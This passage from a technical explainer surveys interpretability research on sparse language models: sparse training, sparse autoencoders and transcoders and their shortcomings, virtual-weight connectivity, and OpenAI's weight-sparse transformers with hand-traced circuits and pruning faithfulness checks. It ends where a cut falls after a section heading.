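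Each layer imitates one round of optimising this objective. A step that lowers Rᶜ turns out to have nearly the form of attention, except that one matrix does the work of the usual three that produce queries, keys and values. A sparse coding step then replaces the MLP. It looks for a sparse list of activations a such that Da is close to the token's vector z, where D is a learned matrix. Starting from a = 0, it applies this update twice:

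a ← ReLU(a − ηDᵀ(Da − z) − ηλ)

The middle term reduces the error in reconstructing z, and ηλ pushes every activation towards zero. If D is the identity matrix, η = 1 and λ = 0.5, then the vector (3, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (2.5, 0.3, 0), the same result the L1 penalty gave earlier.

The objective determines only the form of the layers. Bai and Ma trained the weights on next-token prediction, so nothing guarantees that the trained layers compress and sparsify as intended.

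CRATE models with 2 to 12 layers scored higher than similar GPT-2 models on all three versions of a test in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from a description, but the size of the advantage varied greatly. The 6-layer CRATE scored 6.4 to GPT-2's 3.1 on randomly chosen passages, while the 12-layer CRATE scored 8.9 to GPT-2's 8.7 on a version with shorter passages. The one-layer CRATE did worse than GPT-2 on all three versions. The scores appear to be correlations in per cent, which would make them low for both architectures.

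CRATE predicted text somewhat less well than GPT-2, though it had fewer parameters (81 million compared with 124 million in the largest pair). Worse prediction doesn't seem to explain CRATE's higher scores, because an earlier checkpoint of the same CRATE model had a higher loss but scored 6.6, slightly lower than the later checkpoint's 6.8.

### What great width changes

Bricken and colleagues argued that sparse activations can't make a language model fully monosemantic, because cross-entropy rewards neurons that respond to several features. The Sparse Transformer was trained with cross-entropy, yet its neurons were much easier to describe than those of dense models. Both can be true if the reward for responding to several features depends on how many neurons the layer has.

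Suppose there are 100 equally common features, each of which determines the next token, and exactly one neuron is active at a time. With 10 neurons, assigning 10 features to each gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.30. Assigning one feature to each of nine neurons and the other 91 to the tenth gives a loss of 0.91 · ln 91 = 4.10, so training strongly favours sharing neurons. With 100 neurons, each feature can have its own, so the loss can be zero and sharing has no benefit.

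Experiments on chess support the idea that width and sparsity work together. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on written records of games, where the board position provides known features. They scored how well the best single neuron detected each feature. Making the MLP 16 times as wide as the residual stream raised the score to 0.53. A sparse autoencoder fitted to a model with the usual MLP, four times as wide as the stream, scored 0.45. Making activations sparse usually helped too, especially in larger models, but the strictest limits weren't always best.

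The Sparse Transformer is consistent with the narrower claim that such models can't be *fully* monosemantic. Its average score is below 1, and some neurons' weak activations look mixed. There are also about 2⁸⁹ ways to choose eight active neurons out of 8,192, so TopK would still allow a code in which meaning depends on combinations and no single neuron can be interpreted alone, although the scores suggest that training made little use of such codes.

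Making a model wider may not stop features from sharing neurons by accident either, since some features in the small autoencoder described earlier shared neurons even with 16 neurons per feature. Changing how a model trains might help more in such cases. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) changed which of several solutions training reached, which made small networks more monosemantic without increasing their loss.

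Scoring a sparse model with few neurons would test whether a shortage of neurons causes sharing. If it does, the neurons in the Sparse Transformer with M = 1 and K = 8 should be much less readable than those in the one with M = 32, even though both models have the same number active. Korznikov and colleagues released all 35 models, so other researchers could run this test without training new ones.

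### Beyond children's stories

Children's stories use a small vocabulary and a narrow range of events, so 8,192 neurons per layer may be enough for most of the features they require. A model of general web text would probably need many more. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a five-layer model of this size can't represent abstract reasoning, broad world knowledge or long-range connections in a text. Their scaling law is similarly limited because it comes from one small architecture and one dataset.

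TopK itself works in larger models. Google's *Spark Transformer* used it in a model trained with the Gemma 2 recipe. The model kept 8% of MLP neurons active and nearly matched Gemma 2 on standard benchmarks. Exact sorting can make training up to ten times slower, so the method instead estimates a threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs. *Spark Transformer* aimed to make models faster and didn't test whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. *Gemma3n E4B* documents another Google model, whose configuration sets activation sparsity to 95% in the first 10 of 35 layers and to zero in the rest.

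Mixture-of-experts models provide some evidence about interpretability at larger scale. They divide an MLP into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Yang and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to one very wide MLP in which most neurons are zero. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared experts with dense MLPs across 12 released models, using probes for 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of code. Probes limited to one neuron did better on experts than on dense MLPs, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts.

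Part of that advantage may come from how the comparison was made. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues used the best expert in the best layer and tested it only on tokens the router had sent to it, so its neurons had a narrower range of text to respond to. The results show that many concepts have a dedicated neuron somewhere in the model, but not that most neurons have a single meaning.

Sparse selection can also make the layer's output harder to interpret. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained 19-layer models on 10 billion tokens and scored how specifically a description fitted each entry of the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. An ordinary mixture of experts scored 0.268, below the dense model's 0.375, because each expert could write to every entry and the outputs of different experts overlapped. When each expert could write to only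 one entry of its own, the score rose to 0.523. That model's cross-entropy was 2.42, slightly better than the dense model's 2.45 but much worse than the ordinary mixture's 2.22.

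## Sparse codes fitted after training

The main alternative to training a sparse language model is to train a second network to describe an ordinary model's activations sparsely. This leaves the language model and its performance unchanged, but the description may not match what the model computes.

### Sparse autoencoders

The usual second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record a vector x for each token, such as the residual stream at one layer. They then train the SAE to rebuild x from a few features. The standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues use as their baseline, computes

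z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

and minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|

Each entry of z is the activation of one SAE feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction. The SAE has many more features than x has entries, often 32 times as many. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty. The TopK version drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

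The sparse autoencoder (SAE) loss looks like the penalised losses described earlier, but it doesn't include cross-entropy, and the language model's weights stay fixed. The model still computes with the dense vector x, including whatever the SAE leaves out. The SAE's description of x is therefore incomplete, but fitting it doesn't make the model worse, as a sparsity penalty during training can.

The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct can be important. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. GPT-4's loss rose to the level expected of a model trained with 10% of its compute. By an older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole stream to zero, the same SAE preserves 98.2% of the performance. Zeroing the stream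 raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. An SAE with one active feature per token could reproduce every vector perfectly if it had a separate feature for each possible vector, but those features wouldn't help explain the vectors.

### Transcoders

An SAE trained on the output of an MLP describes that output without showing how the MLP produced it. A transcoder instead learns to imitate the MLP. It receives the MLP's input x and predicts its output y:

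ŷ = D · TopK(Wx + b) + c

A transcoder is trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the MLP's output and ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it. Each transcoder feature has one vector that determines which inputs activate it and another that it adds to the output, as a neuron does. Researchers can therefore replace the MLP with the transcoder and trace a computation through it.

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on MLPs in models with up to 2 billion parameters. It also tested skip transcoders, which add Sx, the input multiplied by a matrix, to the output. A plain transcoder has only k active features, so it can't easily reproduce the many directions in which an MLP responds to small changes in its input. The extra matrix helps with this.

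On Pythia-160M, SAEs scored 70.2% on the detection test described earlier, transcoders 78.7% and skip transcoders 80.9%. Replacing the MLP's output with the reconstruction raised the model's loss by 1.10%, 1.23% and 0.73% respectively. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder scored 79.6% and raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 75.8% and 1.60% for the SAE. However, part of the improvement in loss comes from the matrix S, which is dense and has not been explained. Paulo and colleagues left its interpretation to later work.

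### A test with known neurons

These comparisons can't show whether either method finds the units that the model uses, because nobody knows what those units are in an ordinary model. The units are known in the Sparse Transformer, whose MLPs add up the outgoing vectors of at most eight active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on its middle layer, giving each the correct number of features (8,192) and of active features (eight).

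For each true neuron, they found the learned direction closest to the neuron's outgoing vector and measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They repeated the test with other sparsity settings, including BatchTopK, which shares a budget of active features across many tokens. The table shows the averages.

| Setting | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
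| TopK, k = 8 | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |

The transcoder does better than the SAE, but its average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so many of its directions are still far from the true ones. The SAE's average corresponds to about 62 degrees. For comparison, the best match among 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would have a similarity of roughly 0.23.

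Korznikov and colleagues attribute the gap to the transcoder's stricter task. An SAE can reconstruct the outputs with any convenient set of directions, whereas a transcoder has to reproduce the MLP's response to every input, which rules out many incorrect solutions.

Another, simpler reason may be that the SAE's encoder has to identify which eight of 8,192 neurons were active from an output with only 256 entries, using one matrix multiplication and TopK. Garg and colleagues' formula for linear reading, k² ln n, suggests that doing this reliably takes about 580 dimensions, ignoring constant factors. The transcoder receives the MLP's input, from which the MLP itself selects the active neurons by the same kind of calculation. The transcoder has this advantage in every row of the table, so the extra settings don't distinguish between the two explanations.

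### Choosing the wrong sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues could set k correctly because they had built the model. Researchers usually have to guess how many features are active. According to *Sparse but Wrong*, a guess that is too low makes the SAE mix features that tend to occur together.

Suppose a set of texts is always about dogs and half of them are also about pets. The model represents these two features in perpendicular directions, each with value 1 when present, and the SAE may use only one feature per text. If the SAE feature's direction is "dog" alone, the squared error is 1 in half of the texts, or 0.5 on average. If its direction is "dog" plus half of "pet", the error is 0.25 in every text. The mixed feature gives a better reconstruction even though it describes the model less accurately. Adding another SAE feature for "dog and pet" would remove the error but still not separate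 the two.

*Sparse but Wrong* describes the same effect in an artificial dataset with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE limited to 11 active features recovered all 50 directions. When the limit was five, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built by hand from the correct directions. Training therefore moves an SAE away from the correct directions even when it starts with them. An SAE also mixes features that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign, so a feature for French poetry could have a little of the "Harry Potter" direction subtracted from it.

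In these experiments, lowering the limit to 11 from a value that was too high led to the right features, but raising it to 11 from a value that was too low did not. Keeping the limit too high also mixed features, though many remained correct.

The paper proposes choosing the limit on active features that makes the SAE's directions overlap least, since directions that mix features share components. This worked on the artificial data. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features, and simple classifiers that used a few SAE features also worked best near that number. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active features. But in one Gemma layer, the overlap was almost flat over a wide range above 200, so the method is better at detecting a limit that is too low than at finding the best one.

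Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found that simple patterns of tokens explained SAE features less well when a higher limit let more features be active at once.

### Features that split or absorb one another

The features an SAE learns also depend on its size. A single feature in a small SAE can split into several in a larger one. For example, a feature for words that begin with L might become separate features for different groups of these words. No size gives the correct list, so it's hard to say how many features a model has.

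A related problem is absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion". If the "lion" feature's direction also encodes the first letter, the SAE can reconstruct the same vector with one active feature instead of two. The L feature then stays off on "lion", and a researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Paulo and colleagues found that transcoders had the problem about as often, so copying the MLP's function doesn't prevent it.

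SAEs may also miss many features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested four SAE designs on artificial data made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three still recovered almost none.

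### Weak margins over baselines

One argument against SAEs is that simpler methods often do as well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues found that partly random SAEs had nearly the same interpretability scores as ordinary ones and performed similarly on other tests. One test involves editing a single fact, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on it and the ordinary ones 0.72.

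In the partly random version with these scores, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, so learning the directions does help. The result mainly shows that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions.

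SAEs have also done poorly in practical comparisons, which Peng, Movva and colleagues summarise in *Position* (2025). *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested them on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did not outperform those that used Gemma 2 9B's original activations, even when data was scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning were both better than SAE features at making a model write about a chosen concept. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAE research a lower priority.

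The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a test that compares two ways to control which language Llama 3.1 8B writes in. Adding a direction computed from the original activations scored 84.5, and using SAE features scored 42.3. But the two methods changed different layers, so the SAE may not be responsible for the whole difference.

Peng and colleagues reply that these tasks start with a known concept, while SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. SAE features can't contain information that the original activations lack, so the classification result is unsurprising. But a classifier needs labels, and a researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline may not know what to label. An SAE can supply candidates, such as surprise or protest, which the researcher can test against click counts.

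This is a good defence of SAEs as a way to study text. If a concept predicts clicks on new headlines, it doesn't matter whether the language model uses the concept in its own computation. But explaining the model depends heavily on which concepts it uses, so absorbed, mixed or missing features remain a problem for that purpose. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method.

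### Many weak connections

Even with good features, it can be hard to explain how one leads to another. The direct connection between two features is the inner product of the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later feature reads. Researchers call this number a virtual weight because the model doesn't store it. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so nearly every pair has a nonzero virtual weight.

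In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, jacobcd52 explains that each SAE feature typically depends slightly on many earlier features, and that these small effects can add up. For example, if three earlier features each contribute 1 to a later feature and 400 others each contribute 0.01, the total is 7. A diagram with only the three strong connections would leave out more than half of that total.

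The usual training objective limits the number of active features but not the number of connections between them, so jacobcd52 added a term for connections. The method uses cross-layer transcoders, each of which reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A learned mask keeps or removes each connection, called a virtual weight, and a penalty favours removing them. Other terms in the loss keep the reconstructions accurate and make the sparsely connected version agree with the ordinary one.

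In Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, many of the remaining connections made sense. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" depended on features for "of". But it had 169 incoming connections, mostly from features for "of" in different contexts, because the method had split "of" into many features instead of finding a single direction. Reconstruction was poor, partly because many features were dead, and jacobcd52 doubted that the connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of standard SAEs would.

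### How many connections a model needs

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic measured the effect of removing connections from a model that was not trained to be sparse. The model was a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation layers. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores. There were about 331 million virtual weights, over a hundred times the number of parameters.

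Some large weights had no useful role. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" was to the output "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. This weight is a by-product of passing many connections through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Other parts of the model usually outweighed it, and when it did affect the prediction, it made the prediction worse.

The size of a weight is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner, Wu and Batson instead estimated how much each weight changed the output probabilities, and removed the weights with the smallest effect first.

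| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing 70% of the virtual weights raises perplexity by only about 1%. But removing 85% still leaves 50 million, which is 17 times the number of original parameters. Keeping only 1%, or about as many as there are parameters, severely damages the model.

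A better way of choosing weights probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights improved predictions on average, but about 2.4% of the weights provided 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6% provided 99%. These totals ignore how the weights interact when many are removed at once. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that a different set of features could make the connections much sparser. Their evidence comes from one very small model and one transcoder, and some of the transcoder's features were polysemantic.

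### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Researchers can also look for sparse connections in the weights themselves. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a trained weight matrix W by the product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero. For an activation vector h, written as a row, they minimise the average of

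‖hW − hAB‖²

with a limit on the total number of nonzero entries in A and B. Each unit between the two matrices then reads from a few entries of h and writes to a few entries of the output. Unlike an SAE feature, such a unit can be active on every token, so the sparsity is in its connections and not in its activations.

When Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix, their method needed less than 1% as much data as a transcoder to reach the same accuracy. At equal accuracy, its circuits needed fewer units and connections in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once, the small errors accumulated, so they also had to fine-tune the nonzero entries.

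A transcoder feature normally connects to every entry of the residual stream, so some of the reduction in connections follows from the design. Having fewer connections also doesn't necessarily make a unit easier to understand. A unit that reads from five entries has a short description only if those entries mean something, and in an ordinary transformer they may not.

### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

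All these methods assume that the model's neurons are a poor basis for explaining it. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE features. When the task was to choose between singular and plural verbs, the two kinds of circuit were about equally small for the same accuracy.

Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs for two reasons. First, they treated the entries of the MLP's output as neurons, but those entries belong to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. Switching to the true neurons, between the MLP's two matrices, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the usual method for estimating each neuron's importance was noisy. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with SAEs by using a method that treats the nonlinear steps as linear when tracing effects backwards.

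The researchers also examined questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question, and they picked out 23 with clear descriptions. These included groups for Dallas, for Texas and for naming a capital. For most of 50 such questions, scaling the activation of a single neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

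Finding such small circuits without an SAE weakens one argument for sparse training, but it gives less evidence about whether the neurons in them are easy to understand. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look simple in a test built from sentences such as "The parents are", because the other things never appear in the test. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models, dense neurons were much harder to describe than sparse ones at the same loss. Arora and colleagues themselves say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

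Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's preference for the right verb. Ordinary training may produce circuits with few neurons, but those neurons still seem to have many connections between them. The number of connections is therefore a stronger reason to make the weights sparse during training than the number of neurons.

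## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which as few as one in a thousand weights were nonzero. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the aim as a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

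### How the training works

The models were trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 entries, which the researchers call channels.

Each training step updates all the weights with AdamW, a standard optimiser, then keeps the largest weights by magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. If that fraction is half and an update produces (0.88, −0.51, 0.06, 0.02), the matrix becomes (0.88, −0.51, 0, 0).

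As the limit on nonzero weights tightens during training, the learning rate rises in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Cutting the number a thousandfold therefore raises the rate by a factor of about 32, apart from the usual decay. Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues, described earlier, on a small language task. The gates gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

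The limit on nonzero weights also applies to biases and token embeddings. The one exception is a dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The sparse weights therefore don't need to store common token pairs, and the table's entries are easy to interpret.

The models also have a milder limit on activations. At each point where a layer reads from the residual stream, computes an intermediate value or writes back, TopK usually keeps the largest quarter of the entries by absolute value. TopK isn't applied to the stream itself. The models use RMSNorm because LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's entries, which would turn zeros into other numbers. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

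### Why few connections discourage spreading

Suppose one neuron writes a concept to the residual stream and five later neurons read it. This takes six nonzero weights if the concept has its own channel, and 24 if it is spread over four channels. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, the extra 18 have to come from some other computation. A later neuron could save weights by reading only one of the four channels, but it would get a weaker signal mixed with whatever else uses that channel, and it would lack the connections to cancel those other signals.

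Even if this argument is right, two concepts that rarely occur together could share a channel. Gao and colleagues found that some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks, though much less than in dense models.

Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant leaves each neuron with fewer connections and provides more channels for representing concepts. It also increases the number of places where the nonzero weights can go. Specifying the positions of 1.9 million nonzero weights takes about 3 bits per weight if there are 7.4 million possible places, and about 11 bits if there are 1.9 billion. In the experiments, widening the model this way lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Reducing the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also made the circuits smaller, but it increased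 the loss.

Sparse weights also made the residual stream sparser. Its kurtosis, measured after the last layer, rose when the models had fewer nonzero weights or more weights in total. The logarithm of the average kurtosis ranged from about 2.25 to 4.25. If this is the natural logarithm, the average kurtosis ranged from roughly 9 to 70, compared with 3 for normally distributed values. Some of the rise in larger models could come from their wider residual streams, because kurtosis can't exceed the number of entries. But width can't explain the rise among models of the same total size. Kurtosis doesn't measure whether the large entries have a clear meaning, so the researchers also had to look at circuits.

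### Twenty tasks

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For example, it has to close a string with a single or a double quote, end a list with one bracket or two, or follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they first divided the model into nodes. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single residual channel as one layer reads it or writes to it. They gave each node a number between −1 and 1. Nodes with positive numbers stay in the circuit, and the rest stay frozen at their averages. With the model's weights fixed, they then trained these numbers to minimise

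task loss + c · (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the cost of a node. They used a substitute gradient for the choice between keeping and freezing a node, as in the training of JumpReLU thresholds.

The researchers then searched for the number of nodes at which the circuit just reached a task loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right token. They also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores to correct its confidence. For each model and task, they repeated the pruning with 256 different settings to find good ones.

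At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. But most circuits were still far too large to draw. Across the model sizes compared, the average circuit had from roughly 500 to a few thousand edges. The researchers worked out three circuits by hand, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

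### Closing a string

The simplest of the three has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and closes a string with the same kind of quote that opened it. Its main step uses attention. For every token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the results into shares with a softmax, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values.

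The circuit works as follows:

1. The string opens with one of two tokens, a parenthesis followed by a double quote or a parenthesis followed by a single quote. Their starting vectors write to different residual channels.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP, one for each kind of quote, write to two more channels. The first channel detects quotes, and is positive for both kinds. The second gives the type, and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
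3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The final token's query is always about the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote wherever it is.
4. The head writes the type to a fifth channel, which raises the score of the matching closing quote.

Suppose the detector is 1 on the opening quote and 0 on 20 other tokens, and the query is 6. The quote's share of attention is then e⁶/(e⁶ + 20) = 0.95. If the type channel is 1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.95 after a double quote and −0.95 after a single one, so the sign alone distinguishes the two.

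Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the head's query is constant. Replacing the query with a fixed number on all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. The query is therefore close to constant, but not exactly so.

The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges, including the nine in the circuit. With so few edges, a researcher could plausibly find this circuit by following them, without first collecting examples of the task. Only some of the nodes keep a single meaning across all the training text.

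### Depth as the strength of an activation

The second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with "]" or with "]]", which closes a nested list. The token "[" writes to three residual channels, which a head in layer 2 combines into a value that is high on every open bracket. The head's query is near zero, so it attends equally to all tokens and writes the average of this value to a single channel. The strength of that channel represents the depth of nesting.

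A head in layer 4 turns the strength of the depth signal into a yes-or-no decision. It has an attention sink, a learned score that takes nearly all the attention unless another score is high enough. The depth signal forms the query, so only a strong signal produces a score high enough to draw attention away from the sink and make the model write "]]".

Averaging predictably causes errors on long nested lists, because additional tokens lower the average. Suppose each open bracket has value 1, every other token has value 0, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the circuit classifies both correctly. After 20 tokens, the nested list also averages 0.1, so the circuit classifies it as flat.

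As nested lists grew to about 70 elements, the intact model's depth channel weakened and the probability of the correct ending fell with it, until the wrong ending, a single bracket, became more likely. Gao and colleagues also predicted the opposite error. When they put an unmatched "[" in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, so it doesn't depend on sparse weights.

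One channel has three meaningful activation levels, for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. A half-strength activation can mean a flat list, so checking only whether the channel is active would miss the difference between flat and nested lists.

The researchers tested how often gradations in a node's value matter by allowing every node in a circuit only two values. This worked for many tasks, though the results were noisy. It generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, possibly because each connection has to carry more information when a model has few of them. However, circuits were smaller in models with fewer nonzero weights.

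The diagram of the bracket circuit has seven nodes and four edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. To simplify the description, the researchers left out further channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges, and scaled up two of the remaining activations to compensate. One omitted part was an attention layer that strengthened the same depth signal. It was mostly redundant, since replacing its contribution with a multiple of the earlier layer's output plus a constant raised the loss by 0.0007 nats, compared with 0.004 for deleting it.

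The third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code assigns a value to the variable, one head copies the variable's name to the token for that value. When the name appears again later, a second head uses it to find that token and copy the type. The attention channels in this circuit have 100 edges, and the researchers call their account of it a rough outline.

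### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. GPUs gain little from scattered zeros. An NVIDIA H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with its units for dense matrix multiplication, but only about 60 trillion without them. Training also requires computing gradients for the zeroed weights.

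Training on more tokens lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as an open problem. Gao's team concludes that it will be infeasible to train the most capable models this way. They suggest building sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, in the hope that larger dense models use some of the same circuits.

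### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model could also help explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate between its residual stream and that of a dense model before every attention layer and MLP. To translate from dense to sparse, a bridge multiplies the dense vector by a matrix and keeps the largest entries, while translating back takes only a matrix multiplication. A bridge is therefore much like a sparse autoencoder, except that its features are the channels of a working model with few connections.

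The training loss has three parts besides next-token prediction. One trains the bridges to translate accurately between the dense and sparse models in both directions. The other two push the predictions of hybrid models towards those of the dense model. In a hybrid, one of the two models processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes the computation. Training uses hybrids that start with the dense model and hybrids that start with the sparse one.

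To test the bridges, the researchers changed a channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. For a string that opened with a double quote, they moved the channel for quote type towards its value for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply.

In the second test, the code ended in "return True", so a new line should come next. The researchers moved a channel towards its value for "while True", where a colon should come next. The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply. Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. They show that the translated directions can influence the dense model as intended, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit to compute them.

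### Circuits that differ from the model

Pruning searches an enormous number of circuits for one that does well on a task, and it could find one that the intact model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested for this while repeating the main experiment on a smaller scale. He trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. On two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun, all the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, choosing between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

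Drori counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges. This matters because sparse weights reduce the number of edges even if the circuit has just as many nodes. Ten neurons fully connected to ten channels have 100 edges, but only about ten if nine tenths of the weights are zero.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied image classifiers with most of their weights removed after ordinary training. With 70% and 90% of the weights removed, the circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, but slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits, which used 15% of all nodes. Drori's results suggest that training with sparse weights from the start does more than removing weights afterward, since the sparse models' circuits usually had fewer nodes as well.

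However, the replication showed that pruning can produce misleading circuits. In one test, Drori replaced the pronoun task with a nonsensical one, in which sentences such as "when leo went to the woods," had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit that did this with over 95% accuracy using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

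A circuit can do something the full model doesn't because pruning can remove only some of the nodes whose effects cancel. Suppose that after a male name, three nodes change the score of "is" by +5, −3 and −2, which add up to zero. If pruning keeps only the first, the circuit strongly predicts "is", although the full model never would.

Pruning also changed what some nodes did. In the pruned circuit for question marks, one node looked like a question detector because its activation was negative on questions and about zero elsewhere. In the intact model, the node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question. In a pronoun circuit, an attention head that focused on the name in the intact model attended equally to every token after pruning. The circuit still worked because the remaining value channels were active almost only on names.

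Some circuits failed on new sentences that the model handled well. One task used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first person. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could follow either of two rules:

- Match the gender of the first name.
- Choose the opposite of the second name's gender.

The rules give different answers when both people have the same gender. One unpruned model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when the genders matched, as the second rule would.

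### Normalisation makes weak signals strong

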